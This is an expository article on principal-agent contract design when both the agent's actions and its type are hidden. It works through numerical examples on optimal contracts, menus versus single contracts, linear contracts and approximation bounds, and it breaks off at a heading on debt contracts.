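# Principal-agent contracts when the agent's type is hidden: optimal design, computation and approximation

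## Hidden actions, hidden types and the contract problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to carry out a task, and their interests differ because the principal collects whatever the work produces while the agent bears the cost of doing it. If the principal could observe the agent's effort, it would pay only for the right effort. Usually it can observe the outcome but not the agent's action, a problem economists call moral hazard. For example, a company knows how many units a salesperson sold but not how hard she tried. The standard remedy is a contract that sets a payment for each outcome the principal can observe.

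Many principals also lack information about the agent itself. Salespeople differ in talent, and freelancers differ in what an hour of their time is worth to them. The agent knows these characteristics before it signs and the principal does not, which economists call adverse selection. These private characteristics make up the agent's type, which specifies what each action costs the agent and how likely each outcome is under each action. Health insurance involves both hidden actions and hidden types, as *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) points out. An insurer cannot see whether a customer exercises and goes to check-ups, and it may not know which customers already have a medical condition.

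Hidden actions and hidden types each have a mature theory. Classic contract theory covers agents whose type is known but whose actions are hidden. Mechanism design, the theory behind auctions, covers agents whose type is hidden but whose actions the principal can see and enforce. Much less work covers the two together, and the combination makes payments harder to design and compute than either problem alone.

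### The model with one type

Suppose first that the principal knows the agent's type. The agent can take any of n actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j, one of m possible outcomes, with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal. Both sides know all of these numbers. The principal announces a contract, which sets a payment pⱼ for each outcome j. The agent then picks an action, an outcome j occurs, and the principal collects rⱼ and pays the agent pⱼ.

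Both parties care only about expected money. Let Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ be the expected reward of action i and Pᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ pⱼ its expected payment. An agent who takes action i gets Pᵢ − cᵢ, and the principal's profit is Rᵢ − Pᵢ. The payments cancel in the sum, Rᵢ − cᵢ, so a contract affects this total only through the action it induces. For a given action, the contract only divides the total between the two parties. Welfare is the maximum of Rᵢ − cᵢ over all actions.

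The model includes a zero-cost action to represent the agent's freedom to walk away. Since the agent can always choose this action, its expected utility is never negative, so the principal's profit can never exceed welfare. If two actions are equally good for the agent, it takes the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would be enough to make it choose that action.

Payments are never negative, so the agent never pays the principal. Without this condition, called limited liability, the problem would have a trivial answer, as Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen explain in their survey *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024). The principal would sell the project to the agent for a fee equal to welfare, which few freelancers could pay. Since the agent would then keep all the rewards, it would pick the best action, and after the fee it would break even.

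The older literature ruled out this escape in another way. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) assumes that the agent dislikes risk, because a risk-neutral agent who can bear losses creates no moral hazard problem. In that model, the hidden action forces the agent to carry risk that the principal could have borne at lower cost. In the risk-neutral model with limited liability, the principal may instead have to pay the agent more than the agent's cost.

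### One linear program for each action

The agent's response jumps from one action to another as the payments change, which makes a direct search for the best contract awkward. Many early analyses replaced the agent's choice with a calculus condition, requiring only that the agent's utility be at a stationary point, and Mirrlees showed that this shortcut is generally invalid. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, proposed a different procedure. Fix an action, find the best way to make the agent take it, and repeat for every action. In their setting each step is a convex program. With a risk-neutral agent it becomes a linear program, the task of minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. For action i the program is:

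- minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ pⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ pⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼ pⱼ − cₖ for every other action k
- and pⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The first line is the expected payment, and the second ensures that the agent doesn't prefer any other action. The program has m unknowns and, apart from the limited-liability conditions, n − 1 constraints. The principal solves one such program for each of the n actions, subtracts the minimum payment from the action's expected reward, and chooses the action with the largest difference.

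*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example in which the agent has three actions and the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Cost | Expected reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
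| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Action 3 gives the maximum welfare, 4. The contract (0, 1, 3) pays 1 for the middle outcome and 3 for the best one. Under this contract, the agent's expected payment minus cost is 2 − 1 = 1 for action 2 and 8/3 − 2 = 2/3 for action 3, so it takes action 2. The principal earns 4 − 2 = 2, half of the maximum welfare.

Solving the linear programs gives a better contract. Action 1 needs no payment and earns nothing. For action 2, the principal must cover the agent's cost of 1. It can cover this exactly, for example by paying 1 for every outcome except the worst, which leaves a profit of 3. Action 3 is harder to induce because the agent must prefer it both to action 2 and to doing nothing. For the agent to prefer it to action 2, the payment for reward 7 must exceed the payment for reward 1 by at least 3. The cheapest contract that satisfies this is (0,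 0, 3). Its expected payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, so the profit is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, the highest of the three.

The agent's cost was 2, so it keeps a surplus of 0.5. The principal cannot recover this surplus, even though it knows everything about the agent except which action the agent takes.

The optimal contract pays nothing for the middle outcome, a reward of 1, even though the principal values it. That outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so paying for it would mostly reward the wrong action. The contract pays only for a reward of 7, the outcome that best distinguishes the two actions.

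A program has no solution exactly when some random mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, a condition that Dütting and colleagues credit to Hermalin and Katz. For example, a fourth action might cost 1.6 and give rewards of 1 and 7 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Tossing a fair coin between actions 2 and 3 gives the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5, so no payments will get the agent to take the fourth action.

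A linear contract is much simpler. It pays the agent a fixed share α of the principal's reward. In the example, the agent gets 4α − 1 from action 2 and 6α − 2 from action 3, so it starts working at α = 1/4, with action 2, and switches to action 3 at α = 1/2. The principal earns 3 at either share, keeping three quarters of 4 at the first and half of 6 at the second. Any other share earns less, because raising α without changing the agent's action only increases what the principal pays. The best linear contract therefore earns 3, while the optimal contract earns 3.5.

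### What a hidden type costs

Now suppose there are T types of agent. Type t occurs with probability μₜ and has its own costs, its own outcome probabilities, or both. The principal knows the possible types and their probabilities, but only the agent knows its own type. If the principal offers everyone a single contract, each type chooses the action that is best for itself, and the principal's expected profit is the average over types, weighted by the μₜ.

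A simple example shows how a hidden type can hurt the principal. Success is worth 10 to the principal, and the agent succeeds if and only if it exerts effort. The agent's hidden type is its cost of effort, which is 2 or 5 with equal probability. Because the outcome reveals the action perfectly, any loss to the principal comes from the hidden type rather than from moral hazard.

A principal who could see the agent's type would pay the cheap type 2 and earn 8, or pay the expensive type 5 and earn 5, for an average profit of 6.5. This average is the type-aware optimum, the most a principal can earn when it sees the type but not the action. A principal who cannot see the type must choose one price for success. At a price of 2, only the cheap type works, so the principal earns 8 half the time, or 4 on average. At a price of 5, both types work and the principal earns 5 for certain. At any price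 in between, only the cheap type works, and the principal pays it more than the 2 it needs.

So the principal pays 5. The cheap agent receives 3 more than its cost, an information rent it gets only because it could pass for an expensive one. The rent is paid half the time, so it lowers the principal's expected payoff by 1.5, from 6.5 to 5. The principal can avoid the rent by paying 2, but then it loses the expensive agent's work, which would net it 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. More generally, if the cheap type has probability μ, the principal expects to earn 8μ by paying 2 and 5 by paying 5, so it does better to exclude the expensive agent when μ exceeds 5/8.

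The principal can offer a menu of contracts and let the agent choose one. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, studied agents with both private information and private decisions. He showed that the principal loses nothing by restricting itself to incentive-compatible arrangements in which the agent reports its type and the principal recommends an action in return. An arrangement is incentive compatible if no type gains by claiming to be another, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both.

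Computer scientists began studying types almost forty years later, in three papers that appeared within about a year of each other. The papers differ in what the type contains. Guruganesh and colleagues mostly let outcome probabilities vary and keep costs common to all types, so a type describes how effective each level of effort is. *Bayesian Agency* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) lets both probabilities and costs vary. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) makes the type a single number that multiplies the cost of every action, and keeps outcome probabilities common to all types. The example with costs 2 and 5 is of this kind.

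### Why one program per action is no longer enough

The method for one type starts by fixing the agent's action. With T types, the principal has to fix an assignment of one action to each type, because different types respond differently to the same payments. Given an assignment, the problem is again a linear program. The unknowns are the same m payments, the objective is the expected payment averaged over types, and each type adds n − 1 constraints that keep it from preferring another action. But each of the T types has n possible actions, so there are n^T assignments, each with its own linear program.

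We now add a second, equally likely type to the three-action example, with the same outcome probabilities and double the costs (0, 2 and 4). The table gives the highest profit that a single contract can earn under each of the nine assignments of actions to types.

| | Double-cost type takes action 1 | Double-cost type takes action 2 | Double-cost type takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original type takes action 1** | 0 | impossible | impossible |
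| **Original type takes action 2** | 1.5 | 2 | impossible |
| **Original type takes action 3** | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1 |

The impossible cells are those in which the double-cost type would have to choose the costlier action, because any payments that led it to do so would lead the original type to do so as well. In the best feasible assignment, the original type takes action 3 and the double-cost type takes action 2. The cheapest payments that achieve this are (0, 0.5, 3.5), and the profit is 2.5.

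The contract (0, 0.5, 3.5) is not optimal for either type alone. For the original type, the best contract was (0, 0, 3), with a profit of 3.5. For the double-cost type, the principal does best to induce action 2 at an expected payment of 2, leaving a profit of 2. The type-aware optimum is the average of these profits, 2.75. Average welfare is 3, so moral hazard costs the principal 0.25 in this example. The hidden type costs it another 0.25, which goes to the original type as information rent. Since (0, 0.5, 3.5) is exactly half of the rewards (0, 1, 7), the best single contract for the mixture is the linear contract with α = 1/2, which was not optimal for the original type.

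Nine programs are easy to solve, but with 20 types and three actions there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. A principal who could see the type would need only 60, three for each type, because it could treat each type separately. When the type is hidden, every type faces the same payments, so changing a payment to steer one type may also change what all the others do. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that no method can solve the problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

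### What an approximation guarantees

If the best contract is unattainable, the principal can use one that provably earns a good share of the optimal profit. A factor-ρ approximation earns at least the optimum divided by ρ, so a factor of 1 is optimal and a factor of 2 guarantees at least half. In the one-type example, the best linear contract earns 3 out of 3.5, a factor of 7/6. With costs of 2 and 5, a principal who wrongly pays 2 earns 4 instead of the possible 5, a factor of 5/4.

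The benchmark in an approximation guarantee matters as much as the factor. Guruganesh and colleagues rank the possible benchmarks from highest to lowest: welfare, the type-aware optimum, the best menu, the best single contract and the best linear contract. In the example with doubled costs, the profit of 2.5 equals that of the best single contract, while the type-aware optimum is 1.1 times as high and welfare is 1.2 times as high. A guarantee against welfare is therefore the most demanding, and the same factor also holds against every lower benchmark.

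Such factors usually describe the worst case over all problems of a given size. A class of contracts with a poor factor may still contain an optimal contract for a particular problem, as the class of linear contracts did for the mixture above.

Under an additive guarantee, the contract instead earns at least the optimum minus a fixed amount. Whether that amount is small depends on the scale of the rewards. A loss of 1 is small when rewards are in the thousands but exceeds any possible profit when they are below 1. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore scale all rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1. Even then, if the optimum and the permitted loss are both 0.01, a contract that earns nothing satisfies the guarantee. A multiplicative guarantee would still require the contract to earn a share of the 0.01.

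The same paper combines the two by requiring a profit of at least OPT/ρ − g(ρ), where OPT is the optimum and g(ρ) is an additional loss that should shrink quickly as ρ grows. With an optimum of 0.6, a factor of 3 and an additional loss of 0.01, the principal is guaranteed at least 0.19. The paper allows the additional loss because the problems on which linear contracts do worst, by the multiplicative measure, have rewards that are exponentially small in the number of types. A tiny additional loss is enough to cover the shortfall on those problems, so the factor can stay constant however many types there are.

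## One contract or a menu

When the principal offers a menu, the agent chooses the contract and action that together leave it the most money after costs. An insurer, for example, can sell several policies and let customers with and without an existing condition sort themselves by which one they buy.

The principal learns about the type only through the agent's choice of contract, so a menu helps only if different types choose differently. Every type wants more money, so if one contract paid at least as much as another for every outcome, no type would need the other. Any two contracts on a useful menu must therefore each pay more than the other for some outcome. Linear contracts cannot meet this condition, because the one that gives the agent the largest share pays the most for every valuable outcome, and every type would choose it. For a menu to help, some types must also produce certain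 outcomes more readily than other types do.

### The incentive constraints

Let pᵗ be the contract that the principal intends for type t, and aₜ the action it wants that type to take. If type t takes action i under the contract intended for type s, its expected payment minus cost is

Uₜ(i, s) = Σⱼ qᵗᵢⱼ pˢⱼ − cᵗᵢ,

where the superscripts on q and c mark type t's own probabilities and costs. The menu is incentive compatible if, for every type t,

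Uₜ(aₜ, t) ≥ Uₜ(k, s) for every action k and every type s.

When s = t, this is the moral hazard constraint, which keeps the agent from taking another action under its own contract. When k = aₜ and s differs from t, it keeps the agent from posing as another type while still taking the intended action. When both differ, it rules out a double deviation, in which the agent chooses another type's contract and also changes its action. With three types and three actions, each type has eight constraints, four of which rule out double deviations.

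An agent that has taken a contract meant for another type has no reason to take the action it would have taken under its own. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts a maximum over actions on the misreporting side of the constraint, so an agent compares its payoff from honesty with the best payoff it could get after each possible lie.

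With a menu, as with a single contract, each assignment of actions to types has its own linear program, but the program has mT unknown payments instead of m. A menu gives the principal more freedom, but there are still n^T assignments to try.

### Why one contract per type is enough

Nothing so far limits the length of the menu or shows that a menu is the right thing to offer. The principal could also interview the agent or negotiate over several rounds. Myerson (1982) showed that no such procedure can achieve more than the best honest and obedient arrangement, and *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives a short proof.

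Any procedure in which each type does what is best for itself, including lying or disobeying, can be replaced by a mediator who asks the agent for its type. The mediator works out what that type would have reported in the original procedure, how the procedure would have responded, and what the agent would then have done. It carries out that response and recommends that action. The agent cannot gain by deceiving or disobeying the mediator, because the same gain would have been available in the original procedure, where the agent was already doing the best it could.

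If there are T agent types, a menu never needs more than T contracts. Suppose the principal offers 1,000 contracts to an agent of one of three types. Each type has a favourite, so at most three contracts are ever chosen. If the principal removes the rest, each type still has its favourite and gains no new options. It therefore chooses the same contract and action as before, and the principal's profit is unchanged. Fewer than T contracts are enough when two types share a favourite.

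The argument depends on the principal's ability to commit. Once the agent has chosen a contract, the principal may know its type and would often like to cut the payment to that type's cost. An agent that expected this would not reveal its type. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) point out in *Interacting mechanisms* that Myerson also assumes that communication costs nothing, and that the principle can fail when several principals compete. The principle does not require each type's contract to be fixed, and lotteries over contracts can earn more than any menu of fixed contracts.

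### A menu that earns the whole welfare

In an example task, outcome G is worth 20 to the principal and all other outcomes are worth 0. Two of these other outcomes, the signals A and B, carry some information about what the agent did. The agent is one of three equally likely types.

| | Cost | Chance of G | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 works | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
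| Type 2 works | 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Type 1 or 2 games | 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Type 1 or 2 idles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 3, whatever it does | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Type 1's work produces signal A when it fails, and type 2's produces signal B. Either type can also game the contract by producing a signal with no chance of success. Gaming costs as much as working, and the agent cannot control which signal it produces. Work by type 1 or type 2 creates expected welfare of 10 − 4 = 6, and type 3 creates 20, so the average is 32/3, or about 10.67.

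Suppose the principal offers two contracts. One pays 8 for signal A and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 8 for signal B and nothing otherwise. Type 1's expected payment minus cost is as follows.

| Type 1's action | Contract that pays for A | Contract that pays for B |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | −4 |
| Game | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

Type 1 can do no better than work under the contract that pays for A, so it does that, assuming ties are broken in the principal's favor. To avoid relying on this assumption, the principal can add a payment of 0.02 for G to both contracts. Type 1 then gets 0.01 from working under the right contract and still gets 0 from gaming or idling. The same argument applies to type 2 with the contracts swapped. Type 3 always produces G, which neither original contract rewards, so it is indifferent between them.

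The principal pays types 1 and 2 exactly their cost and pays type 3 nothing. It earns 6, 6 and 20 from the three types, an average of 32/3. This equals the total welfare, so in this example the principal loses nothing because the action or the type is hidden.

The menu would fail if type 1's gaming produced A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. Type 1 would then get 2 − 4 = −2 from gaming under its own contract and still get −4 from working under the other contract, so neither deviation is worthwhile on its own. But if it took the contract that pays for B and also gamed, it would get 6 − 4 = 2. A principal that checked the two deviations only separately would approve this menu, then pay type 1 an average of 6 and get nothing in return.

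### Why no single contract can match it

Merging the two contracts into one that pays 8 for A and 8 for B makes gaming profitable. Under the menu, an agent must commit to one signal before acting, and gaming produces that signal only half the time. The merged contract pays for either signal, and gaming always produces one of them, so it brings 8 for certain, or 4 after costs, while working still brings 0. Types 1 and 2 therefore both game. The principal loses 8 on each of them and earns 20 from type 3, an average of only 4/3.

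To stop gaming under a single contract, the principal has to pay for G as well. Let g, a and b be the payments for G, A and B. Gaming and working cost the same, and for type 1 the only difference is that gaming yields B instead of G, so type 1 prefers to work only if g ≥ b. By the same reasoning, type 2 requires g ≥ a. Covering their costs requires g + a ≥ 8 and g + b ≥ 8. Since g ≥ a and g + a ≥ 8, g must be at least 4.

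Type 3 collects g without effort. The principal therefore pays at least 4 to each type in expectation, 12 in all, out of rewards of 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. Paying 4 for each of G, A and B achieves this minimum and earns the principal an average of 28/3, or about 9.33. Giving up on type 1 or type 2 earns less, because the principal can then earn at most 6 + 20 = 26 from the three types, an average of 26/3.

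| Offer | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 | Profit from type 3 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu: 8 for A, or 8 for B | 6 | 6 | 20 | 32/3 |
| 4 for each of G, A and B | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28/3 |
| 8 for A only | 6 | 0 | 20 | 26/3 |
| Linear contract, α = 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| No payments | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20/3 |
| 8 for A and 8 for B | −8 | −8 | 20 | 4/3 |

The best linear contract cannot depend on the signals, because they are worth nothing to the principal. Types 1 and 2 each get 10α − 4 from working, so they start working when α reaches 0.4, which means paying 8 for G. Type 3 then receives 8, twice as much as under the best single contract, and the average profit falls to 8.

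The whole difference between the menu and the best single contract is type 3's information rent of 4, which the principal pays a third of the time. With only types 1 and 2, the contract that pays 4 for everything except idling would give the principal the full welfare, so a menu would not help.

### How much a single contract can lose

In this example, the menu earns 8/7 as much as the best single contract. Guruganesh and colleagues showed in 2020 that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2, and asked whether it always stays below some constant. Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues proved in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) that it does not. With only three types, a menu can earn Ω(n) times as much as the best single contract, meaning at least a fixed multiple of n. With only two actions besides doing nothing, it can earn Ω(log T) times as much.

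The three-type construction has a parameter k, which is at least 12, and 2k + 1 actions, k of which are useful for type 1. The i-th useful action produces an outcome worth 1 with probability kⁱ/kᵏ⁺¹ and costs (kⁱ − i)/kᵏ⁺¹. Each useful action has k times the expected value of the one before it, but its cost offsets nearly all of that value, leaving a welfare of only i/kᵏ⁺¹. The best action is the k-th, with a welfare of 1/kᵏ.

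Paying for the valuable outcome captures little of this. To move type 1 from action i − 1 to action i, the principal must pay the agent all but 1/(kⁱ − kⁱ⁻¹) of the reward. The amount it keeps, multiplied by the probability of success, is about 1/kᵏ⁺¹ whichever action it aims for, which is about 1/k of the available welfare.

A second outcome, worth nothing, serves as signal A. Its probability under each of type 1's useful actions is proportional to that action's cost, so a single payment for this outcome can cover the cost of every such action. Type 1 is then indifferent among them and takes the k-th action, and the principal keeps the full 1/kᵏ.

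Type 2, which is as likely as type 1, gets in the way. It produces a valuable outcome of its own, with the same pattern of costs and probabilities multiplied by four. It also triggers the worthless outcome equally often under each of its useful actions, and even under an action that costs it nothing. The payment that works for type 1 would give type 2 an expected 4/kᵏ for no effort, four times what the principal earns from type 1. A compromise between the two payments fails as well, because whatever the principal gains on type 1 by shifting payment towards the worthless outcome, it loses on type 2. Guruganesh and colleagues show that no single contract can earn more than 14/kᵏ⁺¹ from the two types together. (A third type, far more common than the others, always produces another worthless outcome. Its only role is to make payments for that outcome prohibitively expensive.)

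A menu of two contracts separates the types. One pays only for the first worthless outcome, at the rate that covers type 1's costs. The other pays type 2 the full value of its own valuable outcome. Type 2 can then earn 4/kᵏ by working under its own contract, the same amount it could collect without effort under the other, so it stays with its own. The principal breaks even on type 2 instead of losing money, and it earns 1/kᵏ from type 1. The menu therefore earns at least k/14 times as much as any single contract.

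This bound exceeds 1 only when k is above 14, and it guarantees a tenfold advantage only once k reaches 140, which means 281 actions. The sums are also very small. With rewards of at most 1, the principal earns 1/kᵏ from a type that occurs with probability about 1/k²ᵏ, so even a tiny additive loss would be as large as the whole difference.

The second result needs many types instead of many actions. The agent can either work, which can produce an outcome worth 1, or take a free action that produces nothing of value. The T types form N groups of 2ᴺ each, so N grows in proportion to log T. If the principal pays only for the valuable outcome, a type in group g starts working when the payment reaches 1 − 2⁻ᵍ. Types in each group are twice as likely as those in the group before and create about half as much welfare, so every group contributes roughly the same expected welfare. A payment high enough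 to get the later groups to work gives the early groups nearly everything they produce, so the principal can't make a good profit on the early groups without losing the later ones.

Each type also has its own signal, which it can produce by working. Its free action produces each of the other types' signals with a small probability. A menu can offer every type a moderate payment for the valuable outcome and a top-up for its own signal. An agent may be tempted by a double deviation, which is to choose another type's contract and then take the free action. But that contract pays for only one signal, which the free action rarely produces. A rent of at most a quarter of the welfare a type creates is therefore enough to deter this deviation.

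A single contract would need top-ups for many signals at once, and an agent who took the free action would then collect them. Raising one type's top-up to compensate would make the free action more attractive to all the other types, so their top-ups would have to rise too. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, however many groups there are, at most 2ᴺ⁺² + 1 types (about four groups' worth) will work beyond the groups that the main payment reaches.

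These lower bounds do not match the best known upper bounds. A menu earns at most O(nT) times as much as the best single contract in general, and at most O(n log T) times as much if all types have the same costs and are equally likely. One construction shows that the advantage can grow with n and the other that it can grow with log T, but neither shows that it can grow with their product. For 10 actions and 1,000 types, ignoring constants, the largest possible advantage is between 10 and 10,000, or between 10 and 100 under the stricter assumptions. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* that the largest possible advantage is of order n when types differ only in their cost per unit of effort.

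Menus are not common everywhere, despite their large worst-case gains. The economists Bajari and Tadelis, quoted by Castiglioni and colleagues, observe that the construction industry does not seem to use menus and relies instead on variants of fixed-price and cost-plus contracts.

### Menus of hypothesis tests

A menu can also sort agents by what they believe. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) applies this to a regulator that approves or rejects proposals, such as new drugs, based on a trial. A company's type is the probability q that it privately assigns to its drug being ineffective. Each contract sets a fee that the company pays to run the trial, a threshold for passing it, and a reward for approval. The threshold is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, so a lower threshold means a stricter test.

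The regulator wants to use a looser test for promising drugs, so that fewer effective ones fail, and a stricter test for doubtful ones. If all tests cost the same, every company would ask for the loosest. The regulator can prevent this by charging more for a looser test, because a company that doubts its drug is less likely to recover the fee.

In one of the paper's examples, approval is worth 100 and the most doubtful company has q = 0.8. The regulator wants at most 25% of the drugs it approves to be ineffective, which for this company requires a threshold of 0.004. An effective drug passes this test only about 5% of the time, and with a fee of 1.3 the company just breaks even on average. Now add a second company with q = 0.5. The same 25% limit allows it a threshold of about 0.175, which an effective drug meets about 53% of the time. If the regulator charges 30 for the looser test, the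 companies' expected gains are:

| | Strict test, fee 1.3 | Loose test, fee 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Company with q = 0.8 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Company with q = 0.5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Each company chooses the test that the regulator would have assigned to it. Any fee between about 25 and 33 for the looser test would have the same effect.

Shi and colleagues describe all the menus that work in this way. Under any one contract, a company's expected gain falls in a straight line as q rises. Each company picks the contract whose line is highest at its own q, so the gain it can secure, plotted against q, forms a convex curve. Conversely, the regulator can use any strictly convex, decreasing and non-negative curve to build a menu that separates the types. Each contract's line touches the curve at the q that contract is meant for. The regulator's decisions are then as accurate as if it knew every company's q, and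 it doesn't need to know how common each type is.

If the regulator controls the rewards as well as the fees, it loses almost nothing by sorting companies this way instead of offering everyone the contract designed for the most doubtful company. Most of what the better companies gain comes from the looser tests, which also help the regulator by letting more effective drugs through. In practice, the market largely determines what an approved drug earns. With the reward fixed, only one menu separates the types, the regulator's loss is no longer negligible, and the menu may not cover every type. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the menu works only for companies with q of at least 0.33.

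The regulator has an easier task than a principal who faces hidden actions. Companies pay to take part, which would not be possible under limited liability, and they cannot influence the trial once they have chosen a test. The regulator therefore has to deter false reports but not double deviations.

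## When one contract is enough, and when the two problems can be separated

A menu helps only if different types respond differently to payments. Some conditions eliminate or limit these differences, and others let the principal deal with the hidden action and the hidden type one at a time. The simplest case is a task with two outcomes, such as work that passes or fails a test.

### Two outcomes

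Suppose failure is worth nothing to the principal and success is worth r. Every contract then consists of a payment for failure and a bonus, the extra amount paid for success. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that no menu of such contracts earns more than the best linear contract. Their proof replaces the menu with one contract that pays nothing for failure and b for success, where b is the largest bonus on the menu.

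Assume first that b lies between 0 and r, and hold every type's action fixed. A type that succeeds with probability q could have chosen the contract with bonus b, which would have paid it at least qb. It preferred its own contract, so that contract also paid it at least qb. The replacement pays exactly qb, so the principal pays each type no more than before.

The types may now switch actions. Each type's bonus has risen or stayed the same, so a type that switches raises its success probability from q to q′. The principal keeps r − b from every success, so the switch gains the principal (q′ − q)(r − b), which is never negative. The replacement contract is linear, with α = b/r.

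In the other two cases, the principal does at least as well by paying nothing. If b exceeds r, every type collects at least qb, which is more than the qr it produces, so the menu can't make a profit. If b is negative, every contract pays more for failure than for success.

For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the principal and the menu has two contracts. The first pays a fixed 1 plus a bonus of 2 for success, and the second pays only a bonus of 6. One type succeeds with probability 0.4 if it works, at a cost of 1.5, and with probability 0.1 if it idles. It does best by taking the first contract and idling, for a payoff of 1.2, since the second contract would give it at most 0.9. The principal loses 0.2 on this type. If the principal withdraws the first contract, the expected payment for idling falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the type now prefers to work. The lower payment saves the principal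 0.6 and the extra successes bring it 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so its profit from this type rises from −0.2 to 1.6.

If failure is worth something to the principal, the same argument still leads to one contract that pays nothing for failure. For success, it pays a share of the difference between the principal's rewards from success and failure, rather than a fixed share of the whole reward.

### Contracts that every type ranks alike

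With three or more outcomes there may be no "largest bonus", because one contract can give type 1 the stronger reason to work while another does so for type 2. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, identify a condition that rules out such disagreement, which they call multiplicative separability. It requires a single list of numbers h₁, …, hₘ, one for each outcome, and a number eᵗᵢ for each type and action, such that

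qᵗᵢⱼ − qᵗₖⱼ = (eᵗᵢ − eᵗₖ) hⱼ

for every type t, every pair of actions i and k, and every outcome j. In words, whenever any type switches actions, the outcome probabilities shift in the same proportions. Suppose that one type, by working, makes the worst outcome less likely by 0.3, the middle one more likely by 0.2 and the best one more likely by 0.1. Another type's work may shift the probabilities by −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, but not by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The types can still differ in any way in their costs and in the probabilities they start from.

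The condition always holds when there are two outcomes, because one outcome gains the probability that the other loses. It also holds if every action produces a mixture of the same "good" and "bad" distributions.

Under this condition, a contract's incentives depend on one number, Σⱼ hⱼpⱼ, which Gottlieb and Moreira call its power. Switching from action k to action i changes type t's expected payment by (eᵗᵢ − eᵗₖ) times the power, so all types agree on which of two contracts gives the stronger incentive. Power therefore plays the role of the bonus, and Gottlieb and Moreira prove that a single contract is optimal whatever the types' costs and frequencies.

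Their proof also removes contracts from a menu, but it must allow for cases where more effort hurts the principal, for example because a contract pays more for some outcome than the outcome is worth. Let g = Σⱼ hⱼ(rⱼ − pⱼ), the principal's gain when an agent's e rises by one unit. If g is non-negative for every contract on the menu, the principal keeps only the most powerful one. If g is never positive, it keeps only the least powerful. If the signs differ, it can scale down all the payments in one of the contracts by the same factor until g is zero, which makes the principal indifferent to which action each type takes. In all three cases, the remaining contract pays no type more for its old action than the menu did.

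This argument depends on limited liability. Because payments are never negative and doing nothing is free, no type leaves when the principal removes its favourite contract. If even the cheapest action costs the agent something, some types may leave, and Gottlieb and Moreira show that a single contract may then be suboptimal even with two outcomes. The argument also depends on risk neutrality. Under risk neutrality, the two parties divide a fixed sum for a given action, so the contract an agent likes best is the one that costs the principal most. A risk-averse agent may also choose a low-powered contract as insurance, which can benefit both sides. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, an earlier paper by Gottlieb and Moreira (2013), finds a more complicated optimum for risk-averse agents, in which the types least likely to succeed receive a constant payment and no rent.

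A single contract is enough partly because the action is also hidden. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, type A succeeds with probability 2/3 if it works, at a cost of 1, and type B succeeds with probability 1/3 if it works, at a cost of 2/3. If the principal could see effort, it would offer A 3/2 for success and B a flat 2/3, on condition that each works. Each offer just covers its intended type's cost, and neither type would gain from taking the other's. This menu fails when effort is hidden, because both types take the flat payment and don't work.

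The condition is strong, and it fails in the task with signals A and B, where a menu earned more than any single contract. In that task, working instead of gaming shifts probability to the valuable outcome from signal B for type 1 and from signal A for type 2.

Gottlieb and Moreira give another counterexample, with one fewer type than outcomes. In the case with three outcomes and two types, each type can idle or work at a cost of 1/2. Idling produces the worst outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. Working raises the probability of the type's own outcome to 1/2 and lowers that of the worst outcome to 1/4. To make a type work, the principal must pay 2 for that type's outcome. A menu can offer each type a contract that pays only for its own outcome, at an expected cost of 1. A single contract has to pay 2 for each type's outcome, at an expected cost of 1.5.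 As the number of outcomes and types grows, the single contract's expected cost approaches 2, while the menu's stays at 1.

For almost every multiplicatively separable problem with finitely many types and actions, a single contract remains optimal after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities and costs. In exceptional problems, however, a menu is better even though multiplicative separability almost holds.

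### Debt contracts

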